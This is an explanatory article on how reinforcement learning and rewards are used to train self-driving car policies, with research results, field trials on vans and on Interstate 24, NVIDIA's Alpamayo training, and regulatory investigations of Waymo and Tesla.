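Training alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of real drives. The imitation kept the driving close to human behaviour, and four reinforcement learning steps for each imitation step worked best. The policy also received hints about which way to correct its driving. After a collision with something ahead, for example, the hint favoured every action that slowed the car.

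| Final stage of training | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with hints | 0.143 |
| Both, without hints | 0.249 |
| Both, with hints | 0.089 |

The imitation planner VADv2 had a ratio of 0.270. If the ratio counts scenes, that is 91 of the 337 test scenes, compared with 30 for the best version of RAD. But without the hints, the policy did no better than one trained only by imitation, so realistic images and a crash penalty alone did not produce the improvement.

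The scenes also differ from real driving in other ways. Other road users replay their recorded movements, and the car moves according to a simple geometric formula that omits tyre slip and brake delay. Gao and colleagues tested RAD only in reconstructed scenes, and they say the rendering is weak for pedestrians, low light and unrecorded viewpoints.

Rendering every step also takes a lot of computing. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) avoid repeated rendering by recording a fixed set of simulated drives, including crashes, and training only on those. The policy can't try new actions during training, so it may overrate actions that are rare in the recordings. To limit this, they pull the policy towards paths interpolated from human driving. They report fewer collisions than with imitation, again only in simulation.

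### Learning the simulator itself

A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from earlier observations and the car's action. The policy drives in these predicted scenes. Because the network learns from recordings, it can produce realistic images and imitate some of the ways people respond to other traffic, while a reconstructed scene with replayed cars can't do both.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained driving policies inside a learned world model and then ran them in a driver-assistance system in real cars. The policies learned to drive like humans rather than to earn a reward.

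Using a world model for trial and error is riskier, because the policy tries things that people in the recordings did not. Suppose human drivers pull out only after an approaching car has begun to slow down. In the recordings, pulling out is almost always followed by the other car slowing, so the model may predict that it will slow whenever the policy pulls out. The policy can then learn to force its way into gaps, which earns a high return in the model but causes crashes on the road. According to Rahmani and colleagues, earlier surveys of traffic simulation had not fully addressed the need for correct predictions after such an intervention and for stability over long drives.

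### Making real inputs look familiar

Engineers can convert real images into the form the policy was trained on, rather than make the simulator more realistic. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, 2019) is an early example from the British company Wayve. It describes a network trained to translate between simulated and real images through a shared set of features. A policy learned to steer from those features by imitating an expert in the simulator, not by reinforcement learning. It then followed a real lane for 3 km without the safety driver intervening, though the test did not cover driving in traffic.

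*Sim2Real-AD* applies a similar idea to policies trained with rewards in CARLA. These policies take an exact overhead map as input. A real van doesn't have one, so the system makes a rough map by labeling the pixels in the van's front-camera image and projecting them onto the ground.

The map is inaccurate: in a test on simulated images, its road area had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.35 with the true map's, and the overlap for vehicles and pedestrians was close to zero. The team therefore continued training the policy in CARLA with maps made the same way, so that it could learn to drive with these errors.

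The policy also outputs a desired speed and curvature instead of pedal and steering commands. A bend with a radius of 20 m requires a steering angle of about 10.4° in the van, whose axles are 3.67 m apart, but 7.7° in a car whose axles are 2.7 m apart. A formula converts curvature to steering angle for each vehicle, so the policy doesn't have to relearn the difference. Calibrating the van took about half an hour.

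Researchers tested two policies on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025. One had trained with the DriveVLM-RL reward, in which a large model assesses hazards over several frames. The other had trained with the simpler VLM-RL reward, which compares single overhead images with text. Neither policy had trained on real driving data.

| Task, 20 runs each | Successes, DriveVLM-RL | Successes, VLM-RL |
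|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Driving around a static obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Responding to a stop sign | 15 | 2 |

Both policies used the same conversion, so the large differences in the last two tasks probably come from the policies. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 runs with DriveVLM-RL and 16 with VLM-RL. The van drove at no more than 15 km/h on quiet roads, and the team calls the trial a proof of concept. Fifteen successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%.

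In harder tests in CARLA, DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell from 57% with exact maps and direct control to 27% with the full conversion, and it ran a red light in 13 of 30 drives. A policy given the rough maps without any adaptation succeeded 20% of the time. The van's success rates were therefore higher because its tasks were easier, not because the system drives better in reality than in simulation.

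Two other recent trials tested narrower skills. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a policy trained for 200,000 steps in a simulated laboratory corridor controlled a small electric mobility vehicle without further training. It avoided an obstacle in every real trial and turned at different points when the obstacle moved, which suggests that it hadn't memorised one path. Its path varied more from side to side than in simulation, partly because real lighting and materials looked different.

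*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a million samples from a simulated policy to train a second network that generates paths for a real car. The car followed a 1.9 km route on a closed course at up to 40 km/h. A person had driven the route beforehand to record the path and speeds, so the trial tested vehicle control, not decisions in traffic.

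### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and industry partners ran a much larger trial in ordinary traffic, with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The aim was to reduce stop-and-go waves, which travel backwards through busy motorway traffic when each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb some of the wave. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), the trial was the largest field test of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic as of 2023.

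Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how little of the driving the learned policy controlled. A central planner suggested speeds based on live traffic data. On 97 of the cars, a policy trained with PPO then chose the speed and following gap for the car's own adaptive cruise control, and a computer pressed the buttons electronically. The reward was

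rₜ = 1 − c₁aₜ² − c₂(vₜ − vₜ*)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄·1[gap too small or too large]

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v* the planner's speed and Eᵢ the fuel use of vehicle i, averaged over n vehicles. The last term is a fixed penalty for an unacceptable gap, and c₁ to c₄ are weights.

To simulate the cruise control, the team drove a Nissan Leaf at different speeds and in different traffic and fitted a model to its responses. They then assumed the model was close enough for the Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas in the trial. An error could do less harm because the cruise control kept its own safeguards against collisions. The team also limited each requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average.

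Training also used data from real traffic. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller developed with recorded trajectories, so the speed changes of the car ahead did not have to be invented. INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, quotes a project researcher whose algorithms saved more than 15% of energy on average, though in simulation.

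Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* that drivers close behind the controlled cars appeared to use less fuel. They put the saving around those cars at 15–20%, but describe it as a trend and caution that exact measurement is complicated. They used nearly 300 roadside cameras that track every vehicle on part of the motorway, and calculated fuel use from the vehicles' movements rather than measuring it in each car.

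This saving is hard to credit to reinforcement learning alone, because the controlled cars also had the planner and their ordinary cruise control, either of which could have smoothed traffic. Separating the effects would require running the same cars on comparable mornings with each part switched off. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the team tested several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI, over five morning rush hours. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) analyses one of the hand-written controllers, so a learned policy wasn't the only thing that could have reduced the waves.

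*CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, also shows that there were few controlled cars, at about 2% or more of local traffic. If each one cut the fuel use of the five cars behind it by 15%, a 2% share would affect 10% of the traffic and reduce total fuel use by 1.5%. If fuel use normally varies by 10% from one morning to the next, a comparison of five trial mornings with five ordinary ones has a standard error of about 6%, which is too large to detect a 1.5% effect. Comparing cars near the controlled ones with cars farther away is more sensitive, but drivers in the two groups may differ in lane, speed or position within a wave.

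### Learning on the road itself

The most direct way to avoid simulator errors is to learn in the real car. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve did this in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, an experiment whose title KE:SAI later reused for its imitation policy. A car learned to follow a lane on a 250 m stretch of road, using one camera. Its reward was its forward speed, and the drive ended when the safety driver took over. Ignoring the discount, the return was therefore the distance covered before an intervention:

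G = Σ vₜΔt

Here Δt is the length of a step. The safety driver decided when to intervene, so lane departures and crashes did not have to be defined in code.

The team made the task small enough to learn from very little driving. The road was short, the speed was low and the policy controlled only steering and speed. Another network compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers, so the policy didn't have to learn from raw pixels. The algorithm stored its past experience and trained on it repeatedly, unlike PPO, which soon discards old rollouts. The team had first tuned the training settings in a simulator. With the compressed images, the car learned to drive the road without an intervention after 11 training drives and about 15 minutes. Learning directly from pixels took 35 drives and 37 minutes.

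Lane following suits this because an untrained car makes a mistake every few metres. Crashes in normal traffic are much rarer. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a car driving around the clock at 40 km/h would crash once every 2.4 years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would take 2.4 years to record 1,000 crashes, each of which could injure someone. By then the policy would have changed many times, and much of the data would be about mistakes it no longer made.

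A safety driver prevents most of these crashes, but the reward then depends on when the driver loses confidence. A cautious driver may stop a manoeuvre that would have ended safely, and a trusting one may let a near miss go without a penalty. Training in simulation first and then fine-tuning on real data reduces the road driving needed, but the system still has to learn to handle the rarest dangers in simulation.

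### Why human reactions remain difficult

Errors in how a simulator models the vehicle's braking and steering are the easiest to correct, because engineers can measure both on an empty road. In the van trial, a conventional controller compensated for most of the remaining difference between the simulated and real vehicle. Images reconstructed from recorded drives are realistic close to the recorded path, but less so for pedestrians, darkness and other viewpoints. Engineers can't learn how people will react to the car from either road measurements or reconstructed images.

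Following a vehicle depends little on how other drivers react, because the driver ahead rarely responds to the car behind. This helps explain why a controller trained on recorded traffic could work on Interstate 24. Other drivers could still move into the gap, which at 50 km/h is about 28 m (two seconds) on the longest cruise-control setting and 17 m on the shortest. A driver who cuts in can force the controlled car to brake and start the kind of traffic wave it was meant to absorb. For cars that controlled acceleration directly, Lee and colleagues added a separate mechanism that detects a safe cut-in and softens the car's response.

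Merging depends much more on how other drivers react. In the earlier merging example, the policy needed a gap of about 11 m to be safe with a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react. Domain randomisation could vary the reaction time from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but a policy that must be safe with the slowest driver would then need almost 16 m. In dense traffic it may wait a long time for a gap that large, showing the same excessive caution as in the braking example.

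Recordings can narrow the range, but most of them show people reacting to other people. Some drivers may give an automated car more room, and others may cut in because they expect it to yield. The most relevant data therefore come from the policy's own driving among people. Each change to the policy can make those data less accurate, because people may react differently when, for example, an update makes the car more assertive.

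## How are rewards used to train cars that drive on public roads?

Developers of self-driving cars often start by training a policy to imitate recorded driving and add rewards later. Imitation teaches habits that are hard to write into a reward, such as how to edge into a busy junction or how much room to leave a cyclist. Developers then use rewards to train the policy on situations that the recordings cover poorly.

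One weakness of imitation is that errors compound. Suppose a policy acts ten times a second and makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 while the situation is familiar. Its first mistake leads to a situation the recordings don't cover, and it gets every later step wrong. If ε is the error rate in familiar situations and T is the number of steps, the policy makes εT mistakes on average in an open-loop test. In closed loop it makes about εT²/2, because the first mistake can come at any step and all the steps after it are wrong too. Going from ten seconds to twenty raises the average from 0.1 mistakes to 0.2 in open loop, and from 4.9 to 18.8 in closed loop. Real policies recover from many of their mistakes, so this is close to the worst case.

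Recordings also contain very few crashes. Waymo's main study of this problem used about 161,000 km of driving. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, that much driving would include about 0.2 crashes.

### Weighing imitation against reward

In that study, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise the return and a measure of imitation together:

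E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] + λ E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

The first part is the average return when the policy drives. The second is the average log probability that the policy gives to the human's action a in each situation s in the set of recordings D. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. Both parts guide the policy in situations similar to many of the recorded ones, but the reward mainly guides it when the recordings contain nothing similar.

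The junction example from the earlier sections illustrates what λ does. Going was worth 0.025 on average and braking first was worth 0.185. Suppose human drivers went 60% of the time because they could tell from small cues whether the other car would slow down, but the policy can't detect those cues.

| Weight on imitation, λ | How often the best policy goes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
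| 1 | 56% |

With λ at 1, the policy copies the human habit but not the judgement behind it, and takes a 10% risk of crashing whenever it goes. The policy depends only on the reward when λ is 0, which works well here, but it would also exploit any loophole in the reward, or stop moving if that earned the most reward. The right value of λ also depends on the size of the rewards. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, a λ of 1 would have the effect that 0.1 has now.

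### Waymo's 2022 experiment

Lu and colleagues trained on 6.4 million ten-second segments of recordings from San Francisco, most of them uneventful. To find hard segments, the team trained a network on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would crash or nearly crash. The team then ranked a separate set of four million segments by predicted difficulty.

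The reward had two terms:

r = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − e, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on it. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 40 cm from a parked van loses 0.6 points, and a car half a metre off the road loses 1.5. The penalty therefore starts before the car hits a vehicle or leaves the road, and in the team's tests this worked better than a penalty of 1 for failures only. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or comfort, because the car was supposed to learn those by imitation.

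The table compares four policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, general test set | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
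| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to drive like the human, still without a reward. On the hardest scenes, imitation with added rewards had 38% fewer failures than this method. On the general test set, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. So rewards helped where Lu and colleagues expected them to, in situations that are rare in the recordings.

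The combined policy also covered less distance, which may explain some of its safety. In a smaller experiment, a small reward for progress made it drive much further without a major loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the closed-loop imitation policy. The combined policy clipped other objects in 8 of its failures and left the road in 2, compared with 16 and 8 for the imitation policy. But in 7 failures it strayed into another lane or merged badly, which the imitation policy never did in this sample. In another 15, a replayed car hit the policy's car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked, so the test may overcount these collisions. The policy also received positions from Waymo's perception system instead of learning from images, and it drove only in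 simulation.

### Learning from a fixed set of drives

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of drives, which avoids repeated rendering but can leave the policy with wrong estimates of how good untried actions are. The risk grows with the number of actions, and Noguchi and Yamamoto let their policy choose among 4,096 possible paths. If all of these paths were equally good and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate would be too high by about 3.6 points on average, and the policy would choose that path. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would drive the path, get a lower return than estimated and correct the estimate.

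Noguchi and Yamamoto varied the weight of their imitation term, which works much like Waymo's. They tested the results in a photorealistic simulator, on ordinary scenes and on scenes with a staged hazard, such as a scooter cutting in.

| Weight on imitation | Crashes in hazard scenes | Route completed in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 52.8% |
| 0.4 | 35.9% | 55.3% |
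| 1 | 48.8% | 45.6% |

Training on the same human paths without any reward led to crashes in 38.2% of the hazard scenes. A well-chosen mix of imitation and reward did better. With an imitation weight of 0.2 and a crash penalty of 10, the car crashed in 28.1% of these scenes. Halving the penalty raised the crash rate to 46.2%. Doubling it raised the rate to 37.2%, and the car completed less of its route.

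The choice of recordings had an even larger effect. The best set came from an imitation policy with two levels of random noise added to its plans. When Noguchi and Yamamoto replaced the noisier drives with completely random ones, the crash rate in the hazard scenes rose from 28.1% to 74.7%. They suspect that driving straight ahead looks good compared with random swerving, so the policy learns to keep going even when it should stop.

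A company's road recordings may therefore be poorly suited to this method, because careful drivers make few of the mistakes that a policy needs to compare with good driving. Noguchi and Yamamoto had to create those mistakes in a simulator. Even their best-balanced policy was far from ready for the road, crashing in 51% of the ordinary scenes.

### How NVIDIA trains Alpamayo

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and outputs a path for the next six seconds. The model first learned to drive by imitation, then trained on 700,000 clips with written explanations. To make false causes less likely, the labelling rules let these explanations cite only things visible in the two seconds before the decision.

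NVIDIA then added rewards, because imitation had left the model with explanations that sometimes described things that weren't there or didn't match the planned path. For each recorded scene, the model generates several pairs of explanation and path, and each pair gets three scores:

- A larger model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.
- A set of rules gives 1 point if the path does what the explanation describes and 0 otherwise.
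- A formula penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerk.

Training uses a form of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the spread of rewards. In the junction example, that division could favour risky driving. A further penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version.

The team added the rewards one at a time on a small version of the model and checked the output it considered most likely.

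| Training | Average path error | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Also for matching the path | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Also for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them sound better but match the driving less closely. Yao and colleagues found the same risk in image models, where a reward for citing evidence did not make the models use it. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving fixed this problem. The safety reward cut close encounters by about 40%.

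All of this training used recorded scenes, so the path affected the score but not what the cameras recorded next. The training therefore did not directly address compounding errors. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports a closed-loop test in which the car left the road in 11% of scenes when the model wrote explanations, compared with 17% for a model that didn't. This test doesn't measure what the rewards contributed.

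NVIDIA also drove a test car with the model in a city and reports that it handled complex situations without human intervention. The paper presents this as confirmation that the improvements in simulation carry over to the road. But it gives no distance for the drive and no comparison with the imitation-only model, so the drive is evidence that the model can produce ten plans a second in a real car, not that rewards made it safer there.

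### Closed-loop training with AlpaGym

AlpaGym adds the missing feedback by training the policy in a simulator, AlpaSim, where every action changes the next camera images. The developer chooses a starting policy, a set of reconstructed scenes and a reward. The policy then drives each scene, and AlpaGym calculates the reward from measures such as progress and collisions. It compares the attempts using GRPO and updates the policy.

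Driving and updating happen at the same time on different processors, so some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the policy. NVIDIA advises developers to monitor how far these rollouts lag behind the current policy, along with the average reward and the failure rate. Its example uses a version of Alpamayo with 10 billion parameters, which needs at least two graphics processors.

The method Knox and colleagues used to check published rewards can also be applied to the suggested first reward, which gives 1 for progress and −10 for a collision. Suppose progress counts from 0 to 1 over a scene, and a crash comes halfway. Driving then earns more reward on average than standing still as long as the car crashes in fewer than about 9.5% of scenes. AlpaSim's public scenes last only 20 seconds, so no one would accept that risk on a road. NVIDIA presents the reward as a starting point, and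 a policy that already drives reasonably well may never come near this crash rate.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced a learned traffic model, so that other cars no longer have to replay their recorded movements. It also announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly with rewards. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to teach smaller models that fit in a car. The model in a production car could then learn behaviour shaped by rewards without being trained on rewards itself.

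NVIDIA's guide leaves developers to measure the gain on their own test scenes, but other teams have published some results from AlpaSim. For *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a research model whose reward resembled NAVSIM's score, reinforcement learning cut the share of scenes where the car left the road from 24% to 12%. Its score for avoiding at-fault incidents rose from 0.27 to 0.37. If this score is the average distance in kilometres between incidents, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, the improved model still caused one about every 370 m. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns against reading the score without also looking at progress and safety incidents.

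*AXE* (2026), an entry in the AlpaSim challenge, takes a more cautious approach to fine-tuning. The team froze the 48.3 million adjustable numbers of its imitation policy and used PPO to train about half a million new ones, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy's behaviour. This limits how much of the policy's good driving the rewards can undo. However, neither the planner's training labels nor the rewards cover traffic lights, and the team warns that the car can drive through a red one.

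### Where human judgement comes in

The projects above use human judgement less directly than the preference methods described earlier, in which people rate the driving itself. At Waymo, people labelled crashes and near misses, and those labels determined which scenes the policy practised on. At NVIDIA, people wrote or checked some of the reference explanations, and a model graded the policy against them. The NVIDIA project used human labels for roughly a tenth of the data and a language model to label the rest.

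This lets each human judgement influence more of the training, but it also spreads any errors. In a check of the automatic explanations, a language model's true-or-false verdicts matched people's 92% of the time. If the grader used in training were wrong at a similar rate, the policy would learn from a mistaken grade about once in every 12 or 13 attempts. Random mistakes would mostly average out over many attempts, but consistent ones, such as always approving a confident explanation, would not.

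Human ratings can also be too coarse to separate good training methods from slightly better ones. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) compares ways to set how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning guides its path, using 358 scenes that Waymo's raters had scored. The best fixed setting scored 8.24, a setting learned with a form of GRPO scored 8.25, and the paper's own method scored 8.30. These small differences are weak evidence of which car people would rather ride in.

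### What companies say about their own cars

The strongest evidence about rewards comes from research models, while the training of the cars that drive the most is known only in outline.

| System | What the developer says learned from rewards | Where it has driven |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2022 policy | Planning, combined with imitation | Simulation |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Explanations and planned paths | Simulation and a test car |
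| Xiaomi's DriveRL | Planning, against rule-based traffic and copies | Simulation and test cars in city traffic |
| Wayve's 2018 car | Following a lane | 250 m of road, with a safety driver |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Reinforcement learning has a role, without a stated share | Public roads, without a driver |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a closed-loop simulator in which the surrounding traffic responds to what the car does. Waymo calls this essential for using reinforcement learning. The paper also describes an AI system called the Critic, which checks driving in simulation and on the road for problems with safety, traffic law and comfort. A separate safety system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among the techniques behind this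 safety system as well.

The account shows that Waymo uses reinforcement learning, but not how much of its cars' everyday driving comes from it. The robotaxis' safety record can't show this either. Even if Waymo is right that its cars already make roads safer, the sensors, maps, safety checks and human support could all contribute to that.

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". The same risk returns if the Critic's evaluations become the training reward, because the policy could learn to satisfy the Critic, just as some planners learned to satisfy NAVSIM's formula. Waymo would then need another measure to check the result.

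Xiaomi's demonstration and Wayve's 2018 experiment are also poor evidence about what those companies sell.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after one of its cars failed to do so in Georgia. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo said it had found a software issue that contributed to such incidents and had updated its cars by 17 November. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, with that software update as the remedy.

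*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 such incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. At least four of the Austin violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

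The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, described one incident in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB says five passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

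A larger penalty for passing school buses would not have corrected the worker's answer. The incident does not show why the car needed that answer, and it may not be typical of the other incidents.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

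That majority is good evidence that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. The period after the update lasted almost a year, and Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the cars had met three times as many buses after the update as before it, and illegally passed half as large a share of them, 60% of the incidents would still have happened after the update. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many buses the cars met in each period.

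Neither agency has named a reward, a label or any other training signal as the cause. NHTSA opened its query to find out what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB's investigation, which opened in January 2026, was expected to take 12 to 14 months. Waymo has said only that there was a software issue. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district also discussed collecting data on the buses' light patterns. That could point to a perception problem, but companies also collect such data to test software or rule out an explanation.

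### A child in Santa Monica and Tesla's red lights

NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car, had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that its own model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

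That comparison starts from the moment the child became visible. NHTSA is also asking how the car is meant to behave around schools at the start and end of the day, including how fast it should have been going before anyone appeared. A policy that learns from a teacher that receives exact positions could learn to drive too fast past parked cars, as in the example of the child behind the van. But a hand-set speed limit or a deliberate choice by Waymo's engineers could produce the same approach speed.

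Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, by contrast, requires a human to supervise it and take over when necessary. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage of an investigation and does not establish that the software is defective.

The agency opened the case because of how the cars behaved on the road, which isn't enough to identify a fault in training. Even in simulation, the Tartu policies ran red lights for two unrelated reasons. A real car could also fail to detect the light, match it to the wrong lane or brake too late. Telling these causes apart would require the car's sensor records, its planned paths and details of how Tesla trained it.
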